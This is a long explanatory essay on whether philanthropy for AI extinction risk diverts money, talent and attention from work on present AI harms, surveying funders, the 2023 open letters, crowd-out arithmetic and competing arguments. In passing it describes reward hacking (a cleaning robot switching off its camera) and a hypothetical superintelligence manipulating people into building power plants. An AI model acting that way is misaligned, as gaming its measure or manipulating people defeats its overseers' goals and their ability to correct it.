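# Does philanthropy for AI extinction risk crowd out funding for present AI harms?

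## The two fields, their funders, and what crowding out means

AI ethics and AI safety are communities of researchers and advocates who try to limit the damage that AI does. AI ethics concentrates on present harms, such as the discrimination, labor exploitation, surveillance and fraud that AI systems already cause. AI safety concentrates on catastrophic risk, the risk of very large disasters such as an attack with AI-aided weapons, and above all on existential risk (x-risk), the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Foundations and wealthy individuals fund both fields. Many AI ethics scholars object to funding for extinction risk because they think it diverts money, researchers and lawmakers' time from people whom AI is already hurting. Others reply that the two kinds of work hardly compete, or that each helps the other. Economists would call the alleged effect crowding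 out, which happens when more resources for one cause lead to fewer for another.

### Two kinds of work

A typical case in AI ethics is an algorithm that a health system used to allocate care. Its designers wanted it to rank patients by need, but it estimated need from past spending on each patient. Because less money has historically been spent on the care of Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, use the case to show how a system can cause harm that nobody intended. An ethics researcher's job here is to find the disparity, trace it to its source and ask who should be held responsible.

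Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophers' worries about superintelligence into a technical agenda. One of the paper's five problems is reward hacking, a textbook case in AI safety, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers set without doing what they wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever it sees no mess could switch off its camera instead of cleaning the room. That would only be a nuisance in a robot, but safety researchers study reward hacking because a system more capable than its overseers might do the same kind of thing and leave nobody able to correct it.

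In both examples, a measure diverged from the goal behind it. According to Roytburg and Miller, the two fields diagnose this problem differently. Safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers see a social system that has passed its old inequalities on to a machine, and they ask whose interests the objective served to begin with.

How separate the two communities are depends on how one draws the line between them. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classified 3,550 papers as ethics or safety according to their source. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences. For safety, which has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they used papers from an earlier literature review, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. The ethics papers dealt mostly with injustice and tangible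 harm, and the safety papers with anticipating what more capable systems might do. The two sets overlapped considerably on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Roytburg and Miller instead sorted papers by keyword. Of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Although about 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, just over half of the authors with two or more papers had published in both categories or written a paper that matched both.

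### Who pays

Many x-risk donors come from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most good per dollar. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a grantmaking platform, covers more than a dozen funders of AI safety. The main ones are:

- Coefficient Giving, by far the largest, gives away mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna; it went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and, by Coefficient Giving (2025)'s own account, has funded AI safety since 2015.
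- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whom Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.
- Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and steers their gifts.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, has a program on "AI resilience" that runs from biological threats and cybersecurity to the effects of AI on young people.

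Older and more general foundations fund work on present harms. The Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation have both made grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In October 2025 Ford, MacArthur and eight other US foundations, including Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Kapor, pledged $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI. The money will go to democracy, education, culture, labor and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

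Neither list sorts cleanly into "x-risk" and "present harms". Humanity AI's remit includes better uses of AI in schools, which hardly counts as repairing a harm. Many ethics researchers would share the OpenAI Foundation's interest in young people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of whose grants go to reducing x-risk, named one of the three tracks in its 2026 main round Fairness, and you would have to look at the grants themselves to tell which total they belong in. The names of the fields can also mislead. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that "ethics" is misleading because some of the most prominent moral philosophers who work on AI are concerned with the far future, and that "safety" is misleading because bias is a safety issue for the people it hurts. Anyone who adds up the money has to decide how to classify the borderline cases, and those decisions can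 change the result.

### How the dispute became public

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

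To support its claim that AI can pose profound risks, the letter cited, among other works, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Its authors replied on 31 March (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but argued that it addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, the rapid growth of synthetic media, and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The same report noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, so funding was part of the dispute from its first week.

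Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their presence fed suspicion, and the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) went on to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The organizers had also anticipated the objection that the statement distracted from present harms, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address the harms that people already feel. Brauner and Chan, who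 had volunteered to collect signatures, reported that this was still the complaint they heard most often.

The signatures on the May statement don't fit the picture of two hostile camps well. Marian Rogers Croak, who led Google's center for responsible AI, signed it, and so did Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote a study of the divide with Gyevnár. But the public had now seen the two fields argue, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas observe in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that the perception of a two-sided conflict later affected how much people who work on AI trust one another.

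### Displacement, imbalance, misallocation

The complaint about resources combines three claims, and people who make it often switch between them. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* discusses the complaint under the heading "Resource imbalance" but describes it as a worry that x-risk diverts attention and funding from pressing social harms. It adds that people in AI safety sometimes dispute that the imbalance exists. But an imbalance is different from a diversion, and an argument that settles whether one exists can leave the other unsettled.

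Displacement is the claim that present-harm work gets less than it otherwise would. Testing this causal claim requires an account of what donors, researchers or lawmakers would have done if x-risk funding had not existed. Nobody can observe that directly, so the evidence is indirect, such as what x-risk donors supported before they took up AI, or whether a foundation that funds both fields cut one when it raised the other. A rise or fall in present-harm funding would not settle the question by itself, because funding could rise despite displacement or fall because of a bad year on the stock market.

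Imbalance is the claim that the present-harm share of all AI-risk funding falls, even if the absolute amount rises. Testing it requires funding totals for both fields over the same years and a consistent rule for classifying border cases. This is the easiest of the claims to test, but it provides the least evidence about causes. Imbalance can still matter because a field with many times the money can hire more people, publish more and place more advisers near governments, even if none of that money would otherwise have gone to the other field.

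Another claim is misallocation, meaning that the x-risk money ought to have gone to present harms, whatever the donor would otherwise have done with it. Blake Richards and colleagues make a claim of this sort in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and argue that the foremost concern should be suffering that existing and soon-to-exist technology can cause. Grant data can't confirm or refute this. Judging it requires estimates of how likely and how bad each danger is and what the next dollar would achieve, plus a moral view about how to weigh the results. Coefficient Giving compares causes on importance, neglectedness (how little money a cause already attracts) and tractability (how far money can help). By those criteria, a funding imbalance favors the field with less money, though a funder who believes there is a real chance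 of extinction will think its importance outweighs that.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, ask people to separate the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. Whether money is misallocated is mainly a question of evaluation, while displacement depends on how donors and institutions behave, so either can happen without the other. For example, a donor who cancels a grant for audits of welfare algorithms to fund research on rogue AI has displaced present-harm work but may still have chosen well. If the money would otherwise have bought a football club, the donor has displaced no present-harm work, though the research may still be a bad choice.

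### The crowd-out rate

Displacement comes in degrees, and the crowd-out rate puts a number on it. It is the number of dollars that present-harm work loses for each extra dollar that goes to x-risk work:

crowd-out rate = (present-harm funding had x-risk funding not grown − actual present-harm funding) ÷ growth in x-risk funding

In a hypothetical case, x-risk funding grows from $50 million to $500 million over some years, while present-harm funding grows from $100 million to $120 million. Present harms' share of the combined funding falls from 67% (100 of 150) to 19% (120 of 620), even though the amount they receive rises by a fifth. A critic who cites the falling share and a defender who cites the rising amount would both be right.

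Neither figure gives the crowd-out rate, because the formula starts from a quantity that appears in no accounts: what present-harm funding would have been if x-risk funding had stayed at $50 million. X-risk funding grew by $450 million, so the possibilities look like this:

| Present-harm funding had x-risk funding stayed at $50 million | Loss to present-harm work | Crowd-out rate |
|---|---|---|
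| $100 million | −$20 million (a gain) | −0.04 |
| $120 million | none | 0 |
| $165 million | $45 million | 0.1 |
| $345 million | $225 million | 0.5 |
| $570 million | $450 million | 1 |

Every row of the table has the same observed rise in present-harm funding, from $100 million to $120 million. That rise is consistent with x-risk money not having reduced present-harm funding at all, or with present-harm funding having been on course to grow nearly sixfold without it. The second case is hard to believe because present-harm donors would have needed $470 million in new money ready to give. The cases in the middle of the table are harder to dismiss.

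Even a low crowding-out rate can mean a large loss for present-harm work. At a rate of 0.1, ten cents of each new x-risk dollar come at that work's expense. In the example, this leaves present-harm work $45 million short, more than a third of what it actually receives, because the increase in x-risk funding is much larger than the whole present-harm budget.

The crowding-out rate is an average over donors with different alternatives. Suppose $400 million of the growth came from people who would otherwise have funded malaria prevention, and $50 million from people who would otherwise have funded work on AI bias. The rate is then 50 ÷ 450, or about 0.11, even though it is zero for the first group and one for the second. The malaria charities have also been crowded out, losing $400 million, but their cause is not part of this dispute.

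### Money, talent, attention and policy time

Critics say the fields compete for more than money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list public attention, public informedness, preparedness and funding among the scarce resources the two fields compete for, and Roytburg and Miller list talent, funding and attention. Money, talent, public attention and policymakers' time matter most for a question about philanthropy. Each must be measured in its own units, and crowding out can be zero in one and high in another.

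Total funding has no obvious ceiling, because new donors can arrive and existing ones can give more. Researchers' time is limited, so when someone moves from fairness research to alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), fairness research loses those hours. But x-risk grants may also recruit people who would never have worked on AI's harms at all, which takes no one away from AI ethics. Lawmakers have limited hearings and staff, so competition for their attention seems likely, though one bill can serve both fields. For example, the signatories of the pause letter and the researchers who attacked them both supported watermarking.

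The total attention given to the two fields may not be fixed. The forum post *More evidence x-risk amplifies action against current AI* describes a survey in which people who answered questions about AI safety first then expressed more support for policy against AI bias. Starting with bias had no significant effect in the other direction. If the result holds outside a questionnaire, the crowd-out rate for attention is negative, as in the first row of the table. However, the survey measured what people said minutes after a prompt, not what they read, vote for or pay for.

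The channels also affect one another. If extinction warnings fill the news for a year, trustees of a general foundation who follow the coverage may decline to fund a proposal on biased hiring software. Present-harm work would then lose money because it had lost attention, and the loss would not appear in the records of x-risk donors.

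## The case that extinction-risk money diverts resources from present harms

The complaint about money predates the open letters of 2023. In November 2022, Timnit Gebru said in the Wired essay "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'" that effective altruist donors were steering AI research toward a hypothetical superintelligence. In the name of safety, she argued, they were helping to pay for a race to build the kind of system that was already hurting people. Sam Bankman-Fried was one of the best-known of those donors, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had gone bankrupt earlier that month.

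Gebru knew from experience what can happen when the organization that pays for research dislikes the results. In 2020, TIME's *Timnit Gebru* recounts, she lost her job as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team after she refused to take her name off "Stochastic Parrots", a paper the pause letter later cited. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. At DAIR, she has since created a place for the kind of interdisciplinary research that is rare at large technology companies.

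Combined with what other critics have written since, the argument runs like this:

1. The money, researchers' hours and attention available for AI's dangers are limited.
2. A few very rich donors decide much of how people use them.
3. Those donors prefer speculative disasters to harms that researchers have already documented.
4. Documented harms therefore lose out.

To reach this conclusion, critics must also assume, though they seldom say so, that the donors' money, or the people hired with it, would otherwise have gone to documented harms. Critics who claim only that the money is misallocated don't need this assumption.

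Newspaper versions of the complaint often leave out donors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what it calls the Distraction Argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the reconstruction comes partly from the argument's opponents. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies frame discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. If it has these effects, it distracts from today's harms. None of these premises involves philanthropy, so someone who accepts them all still has to show separately that grants have the same effect.

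### Why donors prefer distant disasters

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). This view affects which grants donors choose. Suppose, for illustration, that one grant would save 100 lives by correcting a hospital's algorithm, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With 8 billion people alive, the extinction grant saves 80 lives in expectation, so the hospital grant wins. If the donor also counts a trillion people who might live later, the extinction grant saves more than 10,000 lives in expectation and wins instead, even though the evidence about the two grants is the same.

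Richards and colleagues, in their Noema essay, attack an extreme form of this calculation that treats extinction as infinitely bad. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so extinction would outrank every other danger no matter how unlikely it was. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. However, a trillion future people is enough to reverse the ranking above, so a donor doesn't need to assume infinite harm. The one-in-a-hundred-million figure is shakier, because nobody can measure how much a grant changes the odds of extinction. Some effective altruists share that doubt. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes one, who gives mostly to a malaria charity, describing the large expected values in longtermist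 reasoning as "kind of like magic numbers".

Other critics think the calculation would be inadequate even with good numbers. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make their case in *AI and the falling sky* (2024) and a companion piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. They grant that the trillions of people who may live later also count. But they cite philosophers who argue that effective altruism, which stresses impartiality and maximizing well-being, conflicts with movements that start from the standpoint of the oppressed. They want donors and policymakers to work with the communities that AI harms. *AI and the falling sky* ends by proposing that ethicists take extinction seriously alongside other urgent concerns.

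Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace donors' preferences to a longer intellectual history. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is about why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build AGI has roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and that its supporters use the language of safety to evade accountability.

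Much of their evidence consists of overlaps between people and institutions. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live conversation between the two, gives the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism whose Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Listing every ideology for every such person became unmanageable, which led to the acronym. Shared offices are decent evidence that the same circle of people holds these ideas, but much weaker evidence of why a particular donor funds a particular laboratory. A donor can believe that AI might kill everyone without holding any of the other six views.

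The line between "speculative" and "documented" harms is also less clear than the argument suggests. Many present harms, such as biased decisions and wrongful surveillance, are well documented, but others are not. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter wrote in May 2023 that focusing on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet". One of their examples is the water used to cool data centers, an estimated 360,000 gallons a day for a medium-sized one. They add that nobody can be sure how large AI's environmental impact is because the necessary data isn't public. Richards and colleagues, who agree with them about extinction, described AI's carbon emissions as minuscule next to those of computing overall. Critics of x-risk funding can disagree about which present harms are serious, and a donor who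 moved money from extinction to "documented harms" would still have to choose among them.

### Finite attention

Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, makes the diversion claim most directly. In *Unmasking AI* (2023), she writes that treating hypothetical existential harms as more important than existing ones shifts the "flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Swoboda and colleagues criticize her for moving between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them, though they find the same problem in writers who warn of extinction.

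Richards and colleagues give the fullest explanation of why attention to one danger would reduce attention to another. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many risks, and funding has to follow whatever a society identifies as its priorities. People also take cues from each other about what to notice, so public attention tends to concentrate on a few topics. They draw a comparison with asteroid strikes, a known existential risk that societies spend relatively little on preventing. They consider this sensible, because making asteroids a global priority would take resources from more pressing problems such as climate change.

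The argument is strongest for legislatures, which can hold only so many hearings. Richards and colleagues write that funding must go to the problems "we identify as priorities", which describes something like a shared national budget, but private donors don't draw on one. Their essay replied to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which asked for extinction risk to be a global priority, so it makes sense that they had governments in mind. They don't name any grant that a donor took from work on present harms.

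They do make a stronger claim, that prioritizing existential risk may impair efforts against known risks, while "the converse is not true". Part of their reason is that work on present harms would also block some routes to extinction. A superintelligent system that wanted people to build power plants for it would have to manipulate them. Training people to recognize manipulation by today's scammers, and building software that detects it, would help against such a system too. They think studying how a superintelligence might manipulate people yields no concrete defense. If that's right, only money spent on present harms helps with both problems.

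Yet the same essay says that research on existential risk can have immediate benefits, such as detecting manipulative behavior that emerges unintentionally in AI systems. Some existential-risk funding therefore also helps address present harms. How lopsided the relationship is depends on which projects a donor picks, and the essay doesn't try to measure it.

Their examples of regulation are more concrete. Limits on openly releasing AI models might reduce the risk of an autonomous system spreading beyond human control, but might also hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. Requiring researchers to fill in a questionnaire about existential risk could leave them less time to check whether their results are reproducible or whether their models amplify social biases. In the open-release example, a measure against extinction could make present harms worse. This problem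 is different from neglect, and more money for AI ethics wouldn't remove it.

Jecker and colleagues propose a psychological version of the argument, writing that the danger of catastrophizing is that "it sells too well". They argue that privacy hazards and misinformation look trifling next to human annihilation, so people ask why they should worry about algorithmic bias when a robot apocalypse is coming. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used survey experiments to test this prediction and did not find the effect. Jecker and colleagues also write that catastrophizing "steers investors" toward philosophers who work on future threats. They support this with a quotation about longtermists' priorities, which shows where those donors want their money to go, but they don't show where it came from.

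### How donors build a field

Donors can change what researchers work on without taking a grant away from anyone. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how this happens. They call people who work on AI safety an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge.

The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums about how to do the most good. She decides to devote her career to AI's risks, takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and in her spare time reads papers on the forums about making those models safer. Ahmed and colleagues then examine four activities that sustain this community: web forums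 and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

These activities reinforce one another. Career advisers influence which problems talented graduates consider worth working on, forecasts can add a reason for urgency, and prizes show which questions the community wants answered. Graduates then take jobs in industry, universities and policy organizations, where they advise people who have never visited the forums. Someone concerned about biased software could follow this path and end up working on a different problem without ever rejecting the first. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that by building an intellectual ecosystem outside academia, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

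In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body, gave large sums to organizations, research and media projects that expanded the effective altruist and longtermist communities. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues report that the community was "still going strong". That suggests a donor can influence a field after the donations stop, although other donors, including Coefficient Giving, continued their funding.

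The study is limited as evidence of crowding out. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community and say they won't explore parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in depth. They explain how AI safety grew but give no comparable account of AI ethics shrinking, or growing more slowly than it otherwise would have. Ahmed goes further in a podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describing a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own urgency, much of it rooted in American fears that China will build AGI first. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* adopts her group's account and credits this culture with driving much of today's research and policymaking. A study of how one community maintains itself is weak support for such a broad claim.

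Taillandier and colleagues also note that philanthropists have long shaped fields of expertise, and that effective altruists continue to do so with their own measurements. They give an example from outside AI. In the early 2000s, health campaigners began to call illnesses such as dengue and leprosy "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish them from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which attracted more money. Max Dalton, who directed the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2023, later estimated how much good an extra dollar of research funding would do. He had no prior experience with these diseases, and he removed the campaigners' distinction by counting HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria as neglected because they too were underfunded.

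Dalton may have decided well, since malaria kills many people and nets are cheap. But if, as this case suggests, effective altruist donors both rank causes by neglectedness and decide what counts as neglected, a scholar of AI bias who considers her field neglected has little way to challenge their judgment. An interviewee told Taillandier and colleagues that in effective altruism "everybody is self-taught".

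The word "safety" raises the same problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares a scenario in which AI safety covers all harms from AI systems with one in which it covers mainly catastrophic harms from future systems. Under the narrow definition, work on present systems counts as safety research only if somebody can show that it reduces future catastrophic risk. For example, a researcher who audits software that wrongly accuses people of welfare fraud would have to show that the audit reduces that risk. Experts on present harms would also lose their place in political discussions of AI safety. New funds and government offices for AI safety would apply the same definition, so they could exclude work on present harms without any donor moving money away from it.

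This argument assumes that funders use the narrow definition, which may not hold in practice. Funders don't always use it, as the OpenAI Foundation's mixed program on AI resilience shows. The argument describes what would happen if the narrow definition became standard.

### Who benefits from talk of doom

Another criticism is that warnings of extinction benefit the AI companies whose executives make them. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in Nature, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop and control AI, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It adds that talk of doom lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told the journal that letters by industry leaders were "essentially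 drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, makes the argument as a former Google employee. She organized colleagues there against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones, and says the company pushed her out in 2019. Google says she chose to leave. In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity, and said on television that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his. Whittaker responded in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She heard a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI startups saying that present harms "aren't existential to me". She said Hinton hadn't supported colleagues who risked their jobs to raise concerns earlier. She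 thinks the central danger is that a handful of corporations control the technology, and that debating conscious machines helps people avoid that subject.

Gebru said at RightsCon, a digital rights conference, in June 2023 that some of the people who warn about AI have invested heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post that companies use existential risk to look focused on safety, and that politicians use it to cover their failure to deal with present problems. *What Is AI Safety?* calls it "safety-washing" when developers talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

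Swoboda and colleagues examined Nature's claim about investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was growing, but they found no evidence that one caused the other. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both, by interesting investors and worrying other people. Swoboda and colleagues also note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the May 2023 statement along with the executives. Their objection works against the claim that warnings about extinction produce investment, but it has less force against the more modest claim that companies find the subject convenient once people are discussing it.

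The critics also disagree about how the warnings would affect regulation. Nature's editors expect them to weaken it, while Richards and colleagues worry that they could lead governments to control AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons research. Both could happen only if politicians delay rules for current products and write strict ones for future systems.

People in the industry have also made the critics' argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention and expressed skepticism about speculative predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, contrasted "doomsday scenarios" with "immediate" and "tangible" risks around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote the Noema essay with three co-authors.

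Meta, Clegg's employer, had its own reason to play down extinction risk. It published the weights of its main language models for anyone to download, and fear of extinction might lead to limits on open release. Cohere sells language models to other businesses, which probably buy more when they aren't frightened. These men may well believe what they said. But if commercial interest explains why some executives talk about extinction, it can equally explain why others dismiss it, so we can learn little from an executive's position about which risk deserves the money. This weakens Whittaker's argument least, because she wants scrutiny of corporate power whichever risk the corporations prefer to discuss.

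### What would survive proof that no dollar moved

If every extinction-risk dollar would otherwise have gone to malaria nets, private consumption or anything except AI's present harms, Buolamwini's claim about resources would be wrong as far as philanthropy is concerned. So would the assertion by Richards and colleagues that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting resources from work on privacy, bias and labor. Buolamwini's claim about legislative attention would still need a separate test. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, who co-authored "Stochastic Parrots"), told El País in 2024 that the idea of existential threats "takes the focus away" from what matters now. Grant records couldn't refute her claim, because it is about attention rather than money.

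Nearly all of Gebru's argument would stand even if extinction-risk philanthropy took no money from work on present harms, because she objects to what the money builds. If a grant pays for progress toward AGI, and the resulting systems exploit workers or discriminate, present harms grow. The crowd-out rate would still be zero, since it measures only diverted funding. To show that extinction-risk money adds to present harms, she needs evidence about which grants sped up AI development, and tracing where the money came from would not provide it.

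Others argue that extinction-risk money is misallocated because extinction is too unlikely to deserve priority. Richards and colleagues reason that AI depends on people for power, chips and raw materials, that a system could do without us only after someone had fully automated mining, shipping, manufacturing and every other industry it needs, and that each step toward such automation would give people a chance to intervene. Nature's editors wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". These arguments depend on the probability of disaster and on how low it must be before a donor may ignore it. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that dismissing a threat to the whole species requires a far stronger case than the editors had made.

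People still make the misallocation claim, and more recent versions extend beyond AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* examines arguments that capable AI systems would seek power over people. It notes that doubts about these arguments bear on how to prioritize immediate and distant harms from AI, and also on the case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change. This complicates matters for AI ethics scholars, because a donor who became convinced that extinction is too remote to worry about would have a reason to stop funding AI safety, but no particular reason to fund audits of hiring software over malaria nets.

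## The case that the two efforts barely compete, and the case for joining them

Defenders of extinction-risk philanthropy argue that AI ethics loses nothing when a donor funds AI safety if she would otherwise have given to malaria nets or pandemic preparedness. Some go further and argue that worry about one danger of AI raises worry about the others, so present-harm work may benefit overall. Other people want the fields to work together because both fields ask for many of the same rules.

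### Donors with different second choices

The origins of the largest x-risk funder support the claim that the two efforts barely compete. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, trace Coefficient Giving back to GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of a charity evaluator known for recommending malaria nets. The paper cites this history as a sign of effective altruist influence, but it also suggests what else the money might have funded. People who rank causes as a charity evaluator does came to AI because they thought it might end humanity. Audits of hiring software were never near the top of their list, so without that belief they would probably have funded work on pandemics or global health instead, and some might have given nothing.

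The Ford and MacArthur foundations came to AI through their long-standing work on social justice, and biased software looked to them like a new version of an old problem. Their mandates give them little reason to fund research on rogue AI, however much other funders spend on it.

The net crowd-out rate is *d* − *a*, where *d* is the present-harm dollars that each extra x-risk dollar drives away and *a* is the present-harm dollars that it attracts, for instance by getting a general foundation interested in AI. People who point to separate donors claim that *d* is close to zero, and people who think the causes help each other claim that *a* is above zero. If *d* were 0.05 and *a* were 0.08, the rate would be −0.03, so each extra x-risk dollar would raise present-harm funding by three cents. In that case, critics would be right that x-risk giving diverts some money from present-harm work but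 wrong that it reduces the total.

The separate-donors argument is strongest for donors who had a cause before AI. Suppose an engineer gets rich from shares in an AI company and decides to give because her own industry alarms her. She has no older causes, so AI ethics could easily be her second choice, and the first adviser she meets could determine where her money goes. The OpenAI Foundation is a clearer exception, since it pays for work on biological threats and on young people from the same funds.

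The argument doesn't fit governments and companies. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article in Science, noted that the UK had recently put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and that major AI companies were purportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harms from current systems. A company that cuts one effort while expanding the other comes closer to displacement than anything critics have shown about a foundation, though the cuts may not have paid for the expansion and philanthropists didn't make these decisions.

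### When worry spreads

Concern about AI extinction risk and concern about present AI harms may be complements, meaning that attention to one increases attention to the other. Newspapers, for example, don't set aside a fixed amount of space for police misconduct, so stories about incompetent officers needn't displace stories about corrupt ones. If the first kind attracts readers, editors will probably commission more of the second and cut coverage of another subject, such as house prices. Similarly, a reader who has just learned that AI might kill everyone may be more willing to hear that it also rejects job applicants unfairly.

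This may take time. A newspaper has only so many technology reporters in a given week, and one who is covering extinction risk that week can't also cover welfare software. Over months, editors can reassign reporters, as they did when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make the same argument about law. They think serious AI harms of either kind call for oversight at every stage, from design to the adjustments developers make after release. A law against present harms might require the government to screen models before release, which would also give regulators a chance to catch a dangerous one. Lawmakers who later faced a new threat could amend that law instead of starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe could in turn win support for such laws from politicians who have never cared much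 about discrimination or privacy.

One of their examples is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It can reveal both toxic output and how easily someone can manipulate the model or extract dangerous information from it. Another is rules on how AI laboratories govern themselves, which could keep them within the law and discourage a race to release unsafe models. A third is liability for accidents, such as those that self-driving cars cause, which would push companies to test carefully in general.

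Concern about AI can spread from one danger to another even when the remedies conflict, which limits the case for joining the two efforts. Tokson and colleagues suggest that rules against immediate harms might deter open-source AI, which is hard to regulate, and count this in the rules' favor. Richards and colleagues, in the Noema essay, counted limits on open release as a possible harm to transparency and competition. Both could be right about the effects and still disagree about whether to pass such rules. Confining the most capable systems to a few closely watched laboratories might reduce the risk of anyone losing control of them but give those laboratories more of the power that AI ethics researchers already object to.

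Complementarity can also serve the critics. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument of this kind, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty:

1. AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation.
2. Reducing those failings therefore reduces the threat.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover.

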